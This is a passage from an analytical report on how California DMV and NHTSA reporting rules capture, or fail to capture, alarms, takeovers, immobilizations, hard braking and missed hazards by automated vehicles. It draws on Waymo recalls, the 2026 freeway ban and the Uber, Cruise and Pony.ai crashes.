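The form has columns for the permit type, date, time, latitude, longitude and causes, but none for who or what initiated the takeover. A monitor's correct alarm and a driver's takeover after the monitor failed to raise one can therefore produce identical entries. An analyst with the complete file could no longer calculate the share of takeovers that drivers initiated, which ranged from 75% to 86% in studies of the disengagement reports.

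The new reports also describe causes in less detail. The rule requires a plain-language description, and the instructions on the form repeat this, but the entries on the form itself are numbers. The DMV told the industry association that companies can select categories instead of writing a narrative. The category "software issue" covers a failure to see a cyclist, a bad prediction, a poor motion plan and a bug in a monitor. Researchers therefore cannot extend the earlier, rough estimates of how many disengagements perception failures caused. Companies must enter every cause that applies, so the shares of the nine causes may add up to more than 100%.

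The exact time and place are an improvement because someone with the file could match an event to a weather record or a road map. Four decimal places of latitude locate the event to within about 11 metres.

The DMV can also request more data on any system failure, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data and camera footage from before the failure, along with the steering and braking commands. This data would often show whether the car had detected the problem before the driver acted. But the DMV receives it only on request, and can request it only for failures it knows about.

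In deployed Level 3 cars, the system failure report covers takeovers by the fallback-ready user. If the user ignores the alarm and the car stops by itself, this report does not apply because there was no takeover, and the immobilization report does not apply because it excludes Level 3 cars. For privately owned cars, manufacturers may leave out the time and place of a failure.

### Immobilization reports

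An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, it cannot continue driving, and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. The company reports when and where the vehicle stopped, its identification number, the speed limit, how long it stood there and how it got moving again. The company also reports whether the vehicle blocked emergency responders, interfered with an active emergency or stood on rail tracks.

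The immobilization report records alarms only when the fallback goes badly. If a monitor detects a failing sensor and the car pulls over onto the shoulder, the monitor and the fallback have both worked as intended, and the company has no immobilization to report, even if a tow truck collects the car an hour later. The DMV says it merged the reporting of minimal risk conditions into the immobilization report, but this left out the successful stops, which would have provided evidence of correct alarms.

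The form has space for a narrative but no column for the cause of the stop, so a false alarm can look like any other stop.

#### Stops that remote assistance ends

The definition of an immobilization excludes stops where a remote assistant gives advice and the car then drives on by itself. But California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways to remove a vehicle from the lane. A company that follows the list might therefore report stops that a company following the definition leaves out.

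The narrow reading seems more likely, because the form measures the length of an immobilization up to the moment a person drives the vehicle, and a stop that ends with advice has no such moment. The list entry might be meant for a car that remote staff order to the kerb before somebody collects it.

If the new rule had applied during the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, the narrow reading would have produced at most about 63 reports, one for each car that people retrieved. The broader reading, which also counts stops that ended with remote assistance, could have produced up to about 25 times as many, since Waymo logged 1,593 long stops.

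The California Public Utilities Commission does count stops that end with remote advice, so a fleet can report very different numbers of stops to two state agencies for the same evening.

#### San Francisco's objections

In its December 2025 letter, the SFMTA welcomed several of the new fields but objected to the definition. It asked who would decide whether a travel lane was "active", and gave the example of the apron in front of a fire station when no engine is leaving or returning. It wanted the DMV to delete the word and use state law's definition of a highway, but the final rule still says "active travel lane".

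The agency also pointed out that the definition has no minimum duration, and that the rules set no deadline for answering a car's request for help. A car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for a remote worker while its operator maintained that it could still drive. The final definition also has no minimum duration, which would make it stricter than the Commission's two-minute threshold if companies counted every brief stop. But it excludes most brief stops because it requires that a person retrieve or drive the car.

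Another objection concerned the emergency fields, which companies fill in themselves. San Francisco's responders described cars that had driven too close to an emergency scene and then could not move, supposedly because the responders or their equipment were too close. A company might blame the responders for such a stop and record no interference. The SFMTA suggested checking the companies' reports for completeness against information from emergency agencies.

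Such a check would also help measure the reports' coverage. If the DMV matched the two lists event by event, it could count the stops that firefighters knew about but that were missing from the companies' files. The final form still relies on each company's own answer.

The new reports can arrive more than a month after an incident, although California DMV, in its response to San Francisco's agencies, described them as giving it and its local partners near-real-time data. A test car that blocks a street on 1 September need not appear in a report until 15 October, and reports on commercial fleets arrive only once a quarter.

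#### Stops with a shared cause

Companies must also indicate whether several of their cars were immobilized at once, but only if the cars were blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other. If a power cut stranded 30 cars at 30 different junctions, they might not meet this condition. The DMV could still find the cluster from the times and coordinates, but someone who saw only the published totals could not.

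### Hard braking reports

A braking event counts if the ADS slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared (slightly more than half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. The road must also have a posted limit of at least 35 miles per hour.

Suppose a test car is travelling at 45 miles per hour (20.1 metres per second) and brakes at 6 metres per second squared for 0.8 seconds. It slows by 4.8 metres per second, to about 34 miles per hour, so the company reports the braking. If the car brakes equally hard for only 0.4 seconds, it slows by 2.4 metres per second, which is too little to report. The company also doesn't report a car that brakes at a steady 4.5 metres per second squared until it stops, because it never brakes hard enough.

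These reports contain information about urgency that the disengagement files lacked. For each event, the company gives the distance to the object that triggered the braking and the speed at which the gap was closing. If the object was 12 metres away and the gap was closing at 12 metres per second, the car had one second left before contact at that rate. Assuming the object kept a constant speed, the car had to brake at 12² / (2 × 12), or 6 metres per second squared, to avoid contact. At 60 metres and the same closing speed, 1.2 metres per second squared would have been enough.

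A pattern of events with very little time left might mean that the system recognises hazards late or that other drivers keep cutting in front of the cars. The two can look the same in the report, and only a recording would show when the object first became visible.

The company also names the type of object the system perceived, and one option is "no recognized object". These entries could be the most useful part of the new data, because braking hard for nothing is something like a false alarm. According to the California State Assembly, NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking linked to rear-end collisions and closed the case in August 2024, after a software recall. But some "no recognized object" entries may involve real objects, such as a ladder that the software detected but could not classify.

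The braking report covers only braking by the ADS, not by the safety driver. In the grey truck example, the software classified the road as clear and did not brake. If the company also decides that nothing malfunctioned, the missed hazard appears in neither the braking report nor the system failure report. Under the old rule, the company should have reported the takeover because the takeover was necessary for safety.

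#### The 35-mile-per-hour limit

Industry groups opposed the braking reports because hard braking is often the safest response. The SFMTA accepted that a hard-braking event could reflect excellent driving or needless risk, but still supported the reports as an early indicator of crash risk. It objected to the speed-limit condition because, apart from freeways, San Francisco has virtually no roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The city that had seen the most automated driving in the state would therefore probably produce almost no reports.

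The agency argued that this excludes the streets where cars meet pedestrians and cyclists, who can die when a car hits them at lower speeds. It asked the DMV to at least include any braking for pedestrians and cyclists. The county's transportation authority and Los Angeles wanted to remove the limit.

The California DMV replied to the county authority that research links severe braking at higher speeds to crash risk, and that low-speed events would add a lot of data with little predictive value. This is a reasonable argument about workload, but it leaves out the danger to pedestrians on slower streets. Excluding low-speed events also makes the data less useful for studying monitors, because systems most often have to recognise people on crowded streets.

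The same reply gives the threshold as 0.5 g with a loss of at least 7 miles per hour within one second, which is close but not identical to the threshold in the adopted rule.

### Mileage reports and rates

Companies report autonomous miles separately from events. Test fleets report monthly miles for each vehicle and must distinguish miles with a driver from driverless miles. Deployed fleets now report mileage too, so the DMV can calculate an immobilization rate for commercial services, which was impossible under the old rules.

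The mileage figures are not broken down by road type or speed limit. This is a particular problem for the braking reports, because events are reportable only on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Suppose company A drives 100,000 miles, 10,000 of them on such roads, and has 20 reportable events. Company B drives all of its 100,000 miles on such roads and has 100. Dividing by total mileage gives 0.2 events per thousand miles for A and 1.0 for B. If only the miles on those roads are counted, A's rate is 2.0, twice B's.

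San Francisco asked for mileage by county and large city, except on freeways, and Los Angeles wanted a similar breakdown. Either breakdown would have allowed fairer comparisons between places, though it would not have solved this problem completely. The final rule for test fleets requires neither.

Monthly reports also contain small counts. Waymo's automation initiated 21 disengagements in the year to November 2023, fewer than two a month. If system failures are about as rare, one month could have none and another could have four by chance, with no change in the cars. Analysts would still have to combine many months of reports, and the software may change several times over that period.

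### What outsiders can see

The California DMV published the individual entries in its disengagement files, and every study that sorted disengagements by cause or initiator relied on those entries. San Francisco asked the DMV to do the same with the new reports. The DMV replied that raw reports could reveal sensitive safety information, proprietary technology or personal data. It said it might publish aggregate figures, and told Los Angeles that it would provide data by city or county where feasible.

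Companies must also submit a redacted version of their reports and justify what they remove. The California DMV's rule states that this version may be subject to disclosure under the state's public records law, so a researcher could request it. Its usefulness would depend on the redactions. For example, if an immobilization file had no times or coordinates, the researcher could not use it to identify shared causes or match stops to emergency calls.

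Totals alone would support only limited conclusions. A rise in a company's system failures per mile could mean worse hardware, a more sensitive monitor or a broader reading of the definition.

Edge Case Research, a safety consultancy, asked the DMV to create a statewide database of hazards and near misses, modelled on one that the aviation industry uses to share safety lessons. Such a database could include the grey truck even if nothing had malfunctioned, as long as somebody noticed the near miss. The DMV acknowledged the value of sharing such data but said that a central database was outside the scope of these rules.

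## Hazards that no monitor flagged: evidence from crashes and recalls

If a monitor misses a hazard and nobody on board steps in, there is no takeover to log. A driverless car may not even stop, because its software has detected no problem. These misses are found only by other means, such as a collision, a traffic citation, a bystander's video or an engineer who looks for them. The evidence is in federal crash reports, recall filings and accident investigations.

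### Federal crash reports and the 30-second rule

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires the companies it names to report a crash on a public road if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. They have five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or set off an airbag. They also have five days if a vehicle needed towing after a crash involving an ADS. They report less serious ADS crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

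Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out any crash in which the system switched off just before impact. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles while using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the vehicle less than one second before the first impact. If the rule asked only whether the system was on at the moment of impact, many of these crashes would have counted as human driving. Tesla need not have intended this, since a system that switches off when a collision is imminent would produce the same pattern, but the window includes these crashes either way.

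The alarms in the Tesla crashes also came late. Where video existed, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, but in most of the crashes the collision warning came only just before impact. Tesla's cars also monitored the driver by checking for hands on the wheel. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, yet none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the crash. Because a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere, this monitor could work as designed and still miss an inattentive driver.

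A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds, so the window captures almost any late handover, but it can miss some consequences of a fallback. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways but was sent onto US 101 in San Francisco by a routing error in October 2025. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Other vehicles drove around it for 2 minutes and 18 seconds, until an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

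Waymo reported this crash even though its car touched nothing. The order requires a report when a car contributes, or allegedly contributes, to someone else's collision. But if the ADS had switched off when the car stopped, the collision would have happened well after the 30-second reporting window ended.

#### What the crash files leave out

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the narrative. The last two are especially important for studying monitors, because if a car crashed outside its ODD with the system still engaged, its monitor may well have missed the exit. The narrative is the most likely place to find out whether an alarm came before the crash.

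*On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*, a commentary from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, found that companies had withheld the ODD field in nearly a quarter of crashes involving highly automated vehicles. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts almost everything important from its reports, including the narrative.

Even complete crash narratives rarely show that a monitor missed a hazard. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026 that had caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone ran into it in another way. In two, nothing touched the Waymo, and only four had mixed or unclear fault. Most of the possible mistakes by Waymo's cars involved too much caution. One car stopped because it had detected a "potential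 nearby emergency vehicle", which was probably a false alarm, and another vehicle hit it from behind.

The small number of apparent misses could mean that Waymo's monitors rarely miss anything serious, or that most misses don't end in a crash. Waymo's recalls show that at least some misses don't end in a crash.

### What a recall report contains

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a report with NHTSA. The report gives the number of vehicles, the share with the defect, a description of the defect and its risks, a dated chronology and the remedy. In a software recall the share is often 100% because every car runs the same code, so it doesn't measure how often the cars malfunctioned.

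The form also has a field for any warning that might precede the problem. This field would be useful for studying monitors, but Waymo left it blank in three recent NHTSA reports about conditions its cars had handled wrongly: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction zones.

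| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the recall | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Events in the report | 12 citations and one event without a citation | 1 | 13, plus an unstated number of others |
| Dates of the events | September to November 2025 | 20 April 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Did the car detect the hazard? | Yes | Yes | Not always |
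| Collisions | None | None mentioned | None mentioned |

With no reported collisions, the federal crash files would probably contain none of these events.

#### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The method interacted badly with an existing feature that kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move the car forward before the lights had stopped flashing.

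The cars had slowed or stopped for the buses, so their perception was working, and a sensor self-test would have detected no fault. A monitor could have caught the error by checking the planned movement against a simple rule that the car stays put while the stop arm is out. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of monitor a behaviour guard.

The first known event was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo found it through its own fleet monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. In October, its engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped school buses more often than before and traced the increase to the new software. Waymo decided on an urgent fix on 30 October, 38 days after the first event, and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The 12 citations date from 25 September to 14 November.

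The avoidance feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release, so no number of test miles with earlier software could have revealed the fault.

#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. According to NHTSA's file, the defect was that the cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

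The flood was a miss in the sense that the car detected the water but never raised an alarm strong enough to make the car stop. The failure was in the response, so better detection alone would not have helped. The report does not explain why the response was milder on faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping there risks a rear-end collision, and a car that stopped for every large puddle would stop often.

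Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. Its interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. This in effect narrowed the ODD, so the cars have to judge floodwater less often. However, Waymo has to judge when flooding is likely, and it will sometimes keep cars off roads that are dry. The permanent remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report.

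#### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did something similar on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

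NHTSA's file lists two causes but not how many events each one explains. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone. In other cases it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, so the car may have entered the zone to avoid that hazard. These causes call for different monitors. A check on the planned path could stop a car from crossing a line of cones it has detected, but it can't help if the software has not recognised the zone.

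The construction behind the Phoenix closures had been planned in advance, so a monitor could also have checked the car's route against a list of closures, without having to recognise any signs. Waymo's remedy includes operational changes of roughly this kind, along with better recognition of construction zones, lower speeds where the car detects that it may be in one, and more scope for remote assistance.

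Waymo started updating its cars on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The return took a while. Holt (2026) was still reporting it as new on 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

### The order barring Waymo from California freeways

The incursions continued after the remedy. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

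On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones with workers and equipment present (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

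The order was still in force on 18 November, the date of the latest available reports. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV had given no timeline. Waymo had also paused its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply.

Before April 2026, the DMV could respond to such problems only by suspending or revoking a permit. The new rules also let it restrict the types of road a company uses, as the California State Assembly explains. But the DMV's new reports might not have revealed the incursions, because there is no takeover or immobilization to report when a driverless car enters a construction zone and drives out again, and commercial fleets do not have to report hard braking.

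Outside observers can partly fill this gap. Since 2026, a California police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. These notices could become a useful record of misses because they don't require an alarm, takeover or collision, though they would cover only violations that officers happen to see.

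### Alarms and fallbacks that did harm

In the Waymo recalls, the cars kept driving when they should have stopped or turned back. Three older crashes show how the alarm and the response to it can go wrong.

#### Pony.ai, 2021

In the Fremont crash, a rounding error set off a false alarm in Pony.ai's location check. The alarm switched off the automated driving, and the car hit the road divider within 2.5 seconds. If the alarm had triggered a minimal-risk manoeuvre instead, with the car still steering until it stopped, the car would probably have just made a needless stop. The check needed a tolerance for rounding, and the response to the alarm was a separate weakness.

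The crash exposed the fault. The DMV withdrew Pony.ai's permit, and NHTSA opened an investigation that led to a recall of three vehicles. If the same shutdown had happened on a straight, empty road, the car might have rolled to a halt and appeared in the annual report only as an automation-initiated disengagement. The crash also illustrates the 30-second rule, because the ADS was already off when the car hit the divider.

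#### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car was right to respond to the collision, but staying still would have been safest. Cruise explained in its recall filing the next month that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which the car was supposed to pull out of traffic. Pulling over is a common minimal-risk manoeuvre because it usually reduces risk, but a monitor should first have checked whether somebody might be under or in front of the car.

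The regulator almost missed the dragging. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part showing the car dragging the pedestrian. Even when the car has recorded everything, a case file depends on what the company shows investigators.

Staying still can be the wrong response too. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo car. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 miles per hour and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency services lifted the car, according to Understanding AI. A rule that always holds the car still after contact would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco but would not have helped the teenager, because the right response depends on where the person is.

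#### Uber, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her movement history, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

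The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard again. Uber had programmed this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The warning to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the Board named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety management.

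A one-second delay filters out shorter false alarms, but it also makes every correct alarm a second late. Suppose a car is travelling at 43 miles per hour, 1.2 seconds from an obstacle, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It hits the obstacle at about 15 miles per hour if it brakes at once, and at about 40 if it waits one second.

Uber's software was not designed to brake that hard when a collision was unavoidable, so removing the delay alone might not have achieved this reduction. The long misclassification also mattered, because a correct prediction several seconds earlier would have left time to stop. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

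The operator switched off the automation by taking hold of the steering wheel a fraction of a second before the impact. A log that recorded only the mode change would show a takeover by the operator. Investigators could reconstruct the missed hazard and the delayed alarm because they had the car's data from the preceding seconds.

### The missing number of hazards

A single case can prove that a kind of miss exists, and a good investigation can explain it. One case on a flooded road was enough to justify a recall of 3,791 vehicles. But calculating a miss rate also requires the total number of hazards, which recall reports rarely give.

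To calculate a miss rate for the school-bus recall, we would need to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and waited correctly, which NHTSA's file doesn't give. The faulty software was in wide use for about 40 school days, from mid-September until the fix in November. With 3,067 cars, that is roughly 123,000 car-days. The table shows how the miss rate depends on how often a car met a stopped bus, using first the 13 events in the report and then ten times as many, in case most went unnoticed.

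| Each car met a stopped school bus once every | Encounters | Miss rate with 13 events | Miss rate with 130 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 school days | 12,268 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 school days | 1,227 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1,000 school days | 123 | 11% | Impossible |

The recall report is compatible with the car failing to wait for anywhere from about one school bus in a thousand to one in nine. Most people would judge the car very differently at the two ends of that range.

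Dividing by miles does not solve the problem, because most of the miles driven involve no school bus. Waymo's fleet drove almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, by Understanding AI's estimate, so 13 events in two months would be one per 2.3 million miles. During the summer holidays, the same faulty software would have produced hardly any events, and so an even lower rate per mile.

Federal crash reports lack even more basic data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the agency does not adjust the crash counts for either. A company with good data links to its cars may also report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, because it learns of more.

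Waymo must have had some of the missing figures for school buses. Its engineers noticed that the rate of improper passes had risen, and its safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall. The recall report contains neither rate. Publishing both per encounter would have let outsiders judge how serious the fault was.

A company can count encounters from its own recordings only if the cars recognise the hazard. That should work reasonably well for the school buses, since the cars had slowed or stopped for them. It would work badly for construction zones, because a zone that the software failed to recognise might not be logged as one, and the count would then leave out the encounters that matter most.

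An independent list of planned closures would avoid this. Engineers could compare it with the routes the cars drove and check the recording of each encounter, including those in which the car noticed nothing. Unannounced temporary closures would still be missing from the list.

Such a count would also help the DMV judge whether Waymo's June remedy had worked. Suppose the cars met 2,000 closures before the recall and entered 13 of them by mistake, a rate of 0.65%. If they had met another 2,000 closures since June, the three incursions on 5 November would mean the rate had fallen to 0.15%. If they had met only 300, it would have risen to 1%.

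Even these rates would look more precise than they are, because the events came in clusters, like the stops during San Francisco's power cut. The 13 incursions in the recall report happened on three days, and all three November incursions were at the same closure. The number of closures at which at least one car failed may therefore be more informative than the number of cars that drove into one.
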